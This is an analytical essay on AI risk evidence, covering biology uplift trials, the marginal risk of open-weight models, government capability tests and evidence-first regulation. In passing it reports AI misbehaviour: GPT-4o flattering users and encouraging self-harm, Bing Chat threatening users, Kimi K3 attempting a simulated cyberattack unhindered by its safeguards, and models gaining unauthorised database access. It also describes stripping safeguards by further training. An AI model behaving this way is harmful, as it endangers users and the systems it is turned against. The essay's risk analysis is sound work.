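The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by luck from one trial to the next, is roughly

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, so it runs from about −9 to +6 points. This formula is crude when successes are so rare, and a more accurate one, Newcombe's, gives −10 to +7.

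If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, another 6 percentage points would nearly double their success rate. The trial is therefore compatible with both no uplift and a near doubling. Hong and colleagues report an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone. The upper end is above 2 because the true internet-only rate could be lower than 6.6%.

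The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result counts against effects of different sizes. Given nine successes in total, it compares the probability of exactly four in the AI group if AI multiplies the odds of success by a given factor with the probability if AI has no effect. The last column is for someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely.

| AI multiplies the odds of success by | Likelihood ratio | Probability of this effect after the trial |
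|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 7% |

Active Site's result is weak evidence against a doubling and fairly strong evidence against a fourfold increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

### Progress short of completion

Individual tasks produced more successes than the full sequence, so they provide more information about small effects. Active Site's summary gives these completion rates:

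| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. A larger share of the AI group completed this task, and they did so about six days earlier, but the difference in completion rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was significant (P = 0.025). But leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one result will be significant by chance.

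Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because a person has to finish the early steps to reach the later ones, so a group that starts well will probably stay ahead. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

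After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to estimate how probable each size of effect is. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

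The pooled estimate is more sensitive than the main result because it draws on many more successes than the main result's nine. But the researchers chose this analysis after learning that few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one. It is better evidence of a modest benefit than of no benefit, but it is not strong evidence of either.

### Similar models, different tasks

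In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift on computer-based problems. They gave 57 novices questions from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

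Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in the success rate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On three of the four test sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. AI did not help on one long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

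The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and came from the same generation as those in Active Site's laboratory trial. Weaker models are therefore unlikely to explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. The laboratory trial is also fairly strong evidence against a fourfold increase in the odds of completing the core tasks, so the uplift at a computer evidently did not fully carry over to laboratory work.

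Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Anthropic ran its own novice trials in 2025 with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, and the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants. A large effect found in a trial that small may be partly due to chance.

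### What the trials left untested

Active Site's result applies to models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended, so participants had little time to use it. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving the first customers access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hong and colleagues add that newer biology-specific models make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

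The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. More skilful users might therefore gain more. But people in the laboratory who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

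None of these trials tested experienced biologists in a laboratory. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a new model might help them before it helps novices. There are far fewer experts than novices, but an expert needs less help to become dangerous. A trial of novices could therefore find no benefit from a model that would already help a trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge.

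Eight weeks may also have been too short. The AI group was ahead at most steps when the trial ended. With more time, some of its members might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck on assembling DNA, where the models' errors were a particular problem. The trial's results don't show which would have happened.

RAND later published a more alarming paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety assessments can create a false sense of security if they rely on the difficulty of learning hands-on skills. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success suggests that a determined person can manage such work without hands-on training, but it does not show how much an AI model would help.

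### The case against large novice uplift

The trials still provide evidence against one common fear, that the models of 2025 would make beginners competent in the laboratory. Before Active Site's trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. That predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well above the top of the trial's confidence interval, which was 6 or 7 points. If the gain had been that large, the trial would very probably have detected it.

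One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. That was reasonable. The trial's conditions were also easier than an attacker's in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. An attacker would have to manage the whole process, including parts the trial left out.

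Three trials with different designs, at RAND, OpenAI and Active Site, all failed to find a large, statistically significant effect. However, counting non-significant results can mislead, as it did with the trials of clot-dissolving drugs. Most of the measured differences at OpenAI and Active Site favoured the people with AI. Together, the results count against a large uplift for novices and give some support to a small one.

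Hong and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on how large an uplift must be to matter. Their trial could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 15 points but not one with a margin of 3. A policymaker who cited the result as evidence of safety would have to defend the margin, given how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. A company might then release a model before the next large trial and strengthen its safeguards if that trial found more uplift. The proposal applies only where the possible harm between trials is tolerable and the developer can at least partly reverse the release, so it excludes open-weight models.

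## What followed when the case for restricting open model weights was not made?

A company that sells access to a model can still withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights later that year. People came to download the model more than 3 million times a month. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use both cases to show how little a developer can do once it has published a model's weights.

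Some people therefore want governments to restrict powerful open-weight models. Their opponents answer that attackers could do the same damage without those models. To find out who is right about a particular model, someone has to estimate its marginal risk.

### Six steps to an estimate of marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method adapted from computer security. Spear phishing, in which criminals send a fraudulent email tailored to one victim, can serve as an example.

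1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models. Criminals sent tailored emails long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences. The comparison can be with older technology or with closed models.
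5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

The authors have had to explain that "marginal" means additional, because some readers thought they were calling the risk small.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. A 2023 study by Julian Hazell showed that language models can help criminals write spear-phishing emails in bulk. To establish marginal risk, he would also have had to show that the emails get past spam filters, and that the developer of a closed model would have stopped the criminals from writing them. The developer might not have, because the text of such an email can look innocent when only the link is malicious. A company that runs a closed model can still look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, which the publisher of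 an open-weight model does not see.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six of the analyses were incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. The studies didn't show, on their own, that open-weight models had increased the risk to society.

They were less careful with two studies that supported the opposite conclusion. In a footnote, they cite the RAND and OpenAI biology trials as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. Both trials were so small that they provide only weak evidence that the marginal risk is low.

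The authors assessed two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of the first, using AI to find software flaws automatically, to be low because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first, and the authors knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open-weight model. Under the sixth step, they noted that this judgment assumed defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

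The second was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open-weight models still made the problem considerably worse, because anyone could adapt one to depict a specific person and share the adapted version with people who had no technical skill. The authors found clear, documented harm but did not recommend restricting the underlying models, which were already widespread and could run on a phone. They thought it more feasible to act against the adapted versions and the sites that distribute the images.

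The paper acknowledges that its method cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of openness. The method also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### A verdict with two halves

Five months later, the US government used the same idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to advise him on open-weight models. After collecting 332 public comments, the NTIA concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that there was not enough evidence to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

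The claims that restrictions are warranted now and that they will never be appropriate are not evenly balanced. One sufficiently dangerous model could be enough to establish the first, but nobody could establish the second, because that would require knowing about every future model. The true opposite of the first claim is that restrictions are not warranted now, and the agency did not claim to have established that either.

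Developers remained free to publish model weights while the question was open. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". It also said that restrictions would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk. This in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

NTIA's *Recommendations* nonetheless set out a three-stage programme for monitoring risks and responding to them. The government would first collect evidence through its own research, support for outside researchers and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. For each risk, it would choose early-warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. It would then compare the indicators with their thresholds. If an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider restricting access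 to models or taking other measures, such as controlling physical materials that an attacker would need.

Choosing a good threshold is difficult because a size cut-off can miss a small model that outperforms larger ones. Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by size, with a cut-off of "tens of billions" of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to qualify, beats the larger Llama 2 70B on a number of tests.

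NTIA argued that prohibiting open-weight releases would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence policymakers needed. But it acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model, when a restriction would do much less good. Its partial solution was to test the leading closed models, since open-weight models tend to catch up with them. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". If a closed model can do something dangerous today and open-weight models usually follow a year later, the government has about a year to decide what to do.

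The first announcements and news stories about the report left out much of this. NTIA (2024) announced it under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The Associated Press story that PBS ran as *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) opened with the news that the White House was coming out in favour of open-source AI. Neither headline called the models safe, and PBS included "for now". But someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that the government had looked into the danger and found little, when it had said that it did not know.

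### How much monitoring took place

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but part of the work continued. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the government's AI Safety Institute, began publishing tests of Chinese open-weight models. One test, in November 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones.

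In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report put the model level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI had committed itself to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so a developer could not have trained its model on those questions. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought it had only about a quarter as long before open models caught up with a new frontier model.

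A single release can leave much less time than that. Moonshot opened its next major model, Kimi K3, to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

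These evaluations supply some of the evidence that NTIA wanted, but neither the DeepSeek nor the Kimi K3 evaluation states a score at which the government would consider restricting a model. Without such a threshold, nobody could tell from the testers' findings whether Kimi K3 had passed or failed.

In August 2026 the government told companies that its main review programme, a voluntary safety review of advanced models, would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) also reported the exemption and said it applied "at least for now".

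### The moving baseline

The conclusion drawn from the Kimi K3 tests also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. On average, the model reached step 17 of 32 in the simulated attack. The best American closed models reached step 28.5, so by that comparison Kimi K3 added nothing new. But GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June, reached only step 11, so anyone looking for a model to download would soon have a noticeably better one.

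The comparison with closed models can also be too reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. An attacker who buys access to a closed model faces those safeguards, and the developer can close the account. The fair comparison is between Kimi K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on, and that gap may be smaller or even reversed.

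A more serious weakness appears when the same test is applied to one release after another. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and that ten developers in turn publish models that each add 5%. Every model passes. But each one becomes part of the existing risk against which the government judges the next, so after ten releases the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

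times what it was at the start, an increase of about 63%. If the government had kept the original baseline, the second release would already have failed, because two increases of 5% add up to 10.25%.

Small steps are also much harder to detect. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices with only the internet completed the core tasks. The calculation that gave 250 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate gives about 72,000 to detect a 5% relative rise, but only about 570 to detect the combined effect of ten such rises. Researchers who compared each new model only with the previous one could therefore report ten null results in a row while the total effect became large enough for a single trial to detect.

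According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, there was broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness by comparison with existing alternatives. The 2026 edition warned that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own. This danger is easy to overlook because the comparative approach has such wide support.

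One way to deal with this is to use two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is the world before people had capable AI models, with web searches, textbooks and ordinary software. A post-AI baseline includes every model that is already available. Someone deciding whether to publish one model needs the post-AI baseline, since withholding that model won't remove the others. But only the pre-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added in total, and therefore whether a country needs better defences or a different release policy. A regulator could use both by setting a limit on the total increase in risk and estimating how much of that limit each release would use up.

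A fixed baseline has problems of its own. Defences change too, so a model that would have been dangerous in 2023 might do little harm once companies have repaired the flaws it can find. And if earlier releases have used up the whole allowance for added risk, a new developer would have to withhold a model that adds almost none.

Companies have built moving baselines into their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Without that condition, two companies could each relax their safeguards in response to the other. DeepSeek's lowest tier is less vulnerable to this problem because a release in that tier can't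 raise the highest level of capability that people can download, though it might make that capability cheaper.

### Testing the model that attackers will have

A developer that tests only the published version of an open-weight model may underestimate its marginal risk. People who download the model can train it further, which can remove its safeguards or make it better at a harmful task.

OpenAI tried to deal with this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions of the model, as a capable attacker might, to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and cyberattacks. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, they may have been slightly more capable in biology, but they did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI said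 these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is better evidence than a clean result on the unmodified model, because the researchers were looking for the worst an attacker could achieve. But OpenAI was judging its own product and could try only the techniques it had in 2025. Attackers can keep the weights and try again with techniques invented later.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Some companies may have run them without publishing the results, but outsiders can't count those results as evidence of safety. The tests also have no standard form. Most researchers have tested safeguards only against further training, but people can alter a model in many other ways, and a safeguard that survives one kind of change can fail against another.

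A later RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all four approaches for only one family, and for most families they had followed none. The approaches are RAND's own, so a developer might reasonably have tested its models in some other way. But the review suggests that when people say there is no evidence that a recent open-weight model adds to the risk, it is usually because nobody has done the most relevant tests.

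### A framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, published rules for open-weight releases in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a model in the green zone if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after other people have modified it. A model in the yellow zone calls for a restricted or staged release, for example to approved researchers first. The developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone.

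Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't rely on filters or account bans after publishing the weights. They also want developers to test modified versions and to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. Z.AI had already used a staged release for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company let selected security firms test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

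But the framework does not remove the moving baseline. It gives no figure for an acceptable cumulative increase, and it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which keeps rising. Open-weight models that stayed eight months behind would always count as below the frontier, even after they had become far more capable than the models that worried people a few years earlier. The framework's fixed red lines could still catch such models if developers properly test whether they cross those lines.

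The authors also leave out the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI has an obvious interest in rules that let it keep publishing its models.

### What would a ban on one model achieve?

Even people who accept that a model is dangerous may doubt that a ban would help. The journalist Tony Peng argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. If Peng is right, a ban would fail its justification test however dangerous the model is.

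In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng and disagrees with him. Most people who want to use a large model have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from a company such as Amazon or Google, and US law can reach both. A ban would drive the model underground, as bans have done with other illegal goods. MacCarthy concedes that a ban could not easily reach companies and customers abroad, and he thinks reaching them would require cooperation with China.

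How convincing this is depends on the attacker. The largest models need a lot of computing power, so a ban that covered cloud companies could stop many individuals from running them. It would do less against a government or a rich criminal group with its own hardware. Tse and colleagues also warn that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

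Peng's argument is also weaker before publication, when the developer holds the only copies. Withholding a model then achieves little only if people can already get an equivalent. In July 2026, they could not download an equivalent to Kimi K3 for the cyberattack tasks in the British and American tests, since GLM-5.2 did clearly worse. Another company would probably have published one before long, so withholding Kimi K3 might have given defenders only a few more months. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on what they could have repaired in that time.

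## Does requiring evidence first favour doing nothing?

While the NTIA looked for evidence about open-weight models, developers could keep publishing them. Many people think governments should treat AI in general this way, restricting it only after someone has shown that it is dangerous. Critics reply that this rule favours doing nothing, because evidence about a new technology is scarce at first and the companies best able to provide it may not want to.

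The two sides clashed over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), it would have made developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms. If a model cost at least $100 million to train, its developer would also have had to disclose how it prevented large-scale harm and when it would shut the model down. Both chambers passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

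### The case for waiting

A restriction causes losses immediately, whether or not the danger is real. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, made this point about SB 1047 in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). The bill would have held developers liable when other people misused their models, so she expected developers to stop publishing the open models that smaller companies depend on. It would also have required developers to be able to switch their models off, and Lofgren argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that could disappear at any time. She added that these losses were not entirely speculative, because Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe, a decision she attributed to the rules there.

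Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) warned that if only a few large firms had to comply with SB 1047, those firms could use their influence over regulators to protect their own power. A bad rule would then be hard to repeal because wealthy firms would defend it. Even supporters of early regulation accept part of this argument. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's later AI law, warns that governments that respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies.

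Lawmakers who act early may also choose the wrong target. Lofgren pointed out that developers did not yet have standardised tests for whether a model could cause the "critical harm" in the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs, because California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a model.

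Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes a more general version of the argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). His firm invests in technology companies, so it has a financial stake in how governments regulate AI. Casado points out that existing laws on computer systems already apply to AI, and he wants governments to go beyond those laws only once they understand AI's marginal risk.

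But Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. This is a much harder test to pass than the one Kapoor and colleagues proposed, which measures only how much risk a model adds. If AI made fraud ten times as common, the marginal risk would be large by their definition but might be zero by Casado's, because fraud is an old crime.

One claim in Lofgren's letter also goes beyond its evidence. She accepted that the risks of open models might justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise" and cited the NTIA report. The NTIA had found too little evidence to decide either way. Lofgren herself complained that good tests did not exist, which is a reason to doubt any confident conclusion about the risk, including that it is low.

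Newsom's veto is not a clear example of the evidence-first position. He wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill ignored where and how people would use a model, and that it drew on no analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

### What happened with GPT-2

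People who favour waiting often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Its ability to write coherent paragraphs was impressive at the time. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

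OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version led it to reconsider. Release had therefore become the default, and stopping it would take evidence of harm.

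In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full GPT-2 model. However, its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

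Another finding made OpenAI more willing to publish. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the August version. But the May version had scored 6.07, so the score had risen more than four times as much since May as since August. OpenAI's comparison with the August version had the weakness of any moving baseline, which is that small increases can add up to a large one, although this seems to have made little difference in this case.

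Casado writes that many people called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effects on security threats. This is good evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, and much better evidence than OpenAI had in November 2019, when the public had not yet had a chance to misuse the largest version.

The absence of serious harm from GPT-2 is only weak evidence that OpenAI's caution was a mistake. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance that GPT-2 would cause serious harm, while a sceptic put the chance at 0.1%. The probability of no serious harm was then 95% on OpenAI's view and 99.9% on the sceptic's, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. Someone who initially found the two views equally plausible should still give OpenAI's view a probability of about 49% after seeing no serious harm.

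A longer record would be much more informative. If developers gave twenty independent warnings of this kind and no harm followed any of them, the ratio would fall to about 0.37, and the same person should lower the probability of the cautious view to about 27%. Critics of AI warnings would therefore have a stronger case if they counted all the warnings and their outcomes instead of picking one that failed.

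OpenAI's caution delayed the full GPT-2 model by nine months and gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But according to CSET, several outsiders replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, so withholding it could not have protected anyone for long. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's handling of the release but took no position on whether withholding the model was right. One of its complaints was that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them.

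Casado's other example is the 2024 US presidential election. He writes that there was not a single meaningful example of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) skewing the result. This is some evidence against a large, obvious effect, but weaker evidence against a small one, because it is hard to measure whether a fake video changed a few thousand votes.

Later evidence also undermines his broader conclusion that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". Singer and colleagues report that by November 2026, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. GPT-2's harmless record could not have ruled this out, because GPT-2 could not do these things.

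### Who produces the evidence?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policymakers need evidence. But they argue that the available evidence covers a biased sample of the risks, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some of them.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Nobody was hurt, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the mistake.

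Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. A language model that insults an ethnic group is easy to catch, and developers can train it to stop. It is harder to detect that the same model still associates members of that group with worse jobs. A policy that requires clear evidence is therefore likely to address the insults first, even if the subtler bias does more damage.

Disasters without precedent are harder still. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful launches before it broke apart in 1986. The rule of three is a poor approximation for so few trials, but the exact calculation behind it gives an upper limit of 28% on the chance of failure per launch, so nine successes were compatible with a very dangerous shuttle. According to Casper and colleagues, those successes nonetheless contributed to engineers neglecting safety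 warnings.

Finally, much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty members had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Companies therefore have an opportunity to influence the research, but these figures don't measure how much they have distorted it.

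Casper and colleagues compare this situation with the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and place his words beside a similar passage from Lofgren and her colleagues. The striking resemblance cannot show that Lofgren was wrong, because people ask for more evidence in similar terms whether a danger is real or imaginary.

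According to Hiscott, British American Tobacco went beyond asking for evidence and concealed evidence that smoking was dangerous. An AI company would be a close parallel if it hid a test result that showed danger, but not if it sincerely doubted a forecast. Hiscott acknowledges that the analogy is also limited because some leaders of AI companies publicly emphasise the risks of their own products, though she adds that they may do so partly to persuade regulators to rely on them.

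Tobacco and GPT-2 are both poor guides to how often early warnings prove correct, because each side chose its example after the outcome was known. The tobacco case still shows that a requirement for evidence can be easy to exploit when the industry controls much of that evidence.

### How the rule can cause the lack of evidence

Outsiders usually cannot test a model before its release unless the developer gives them access. Suppose the government will not require developers to test their models or report the results until someone shows that the models are dangerous. Only the developers could show this, and they have no duty to do so. The government may then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act, although its own rule partly caused that lack.

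Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers test for a particular danger, a test detects it in 60% of dangerous models, and developers publish 30% of the bad results. The public then learns about only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9% of dangerous models. If nobody publishes false alarms, the likelihood ratio of hearing nothing, for dangerous versus safe models, is 0.91. Someone who gave a model a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that only to about 48% after hearing nothing.

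Now suppose the law requires every developer to run the test and publish the result, and all of them comply. The public learns of 60% of dangerous models, so the likelihood ratio of hearing nothing falls to 0.4 and the same person's estimate drops to about 29%. The duty to report therefore exposes more dangerous models and also makes a good record more reassuring, which gives people who think the risks are exaggerated a reason to support it too.

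This argument supports process regulation, which Casper and colleagues distinguish from substantive regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

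They propose 15 goals for such rules. One is to set up government institutes that study AI risks. Nine would make developers register their most powerful models and keep records of:

- what each model is for and how large it is
- their own assessments of its risks
- independent assessments of its risks
- their plans for reducing those risks
- how people use the model after release
- their security measures
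- the computing power they use
- their procedures for shutting a model down

Under two more goals, developers would give these records to regulators in full and to the public in redacted form, and courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

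Without mandatory records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side win a lawsuit. A company that could lose in court because it documented a problem may prefer not to look for problems. Requiring companies to investigate and keep records removes some of the advantage of not doing so.

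One objection is that these duties cost money too. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually impose much lighter burdens than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to do some of this work. This reply is convincing for registration, where the main risk is some unnecessary paperwork, but less so for independent risk assessments, which could be expensive for a small company. If a developer had to finish an assessment before release, the duty to produce evidence would also delay the model, so the duty would need some justification as a release measure.

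Others worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers to go further, which is how evidence is supposed to work. That answer depends on policymakers reading the evidence fairly, but a long list of minor incidents could frighten them into passing a bad law.

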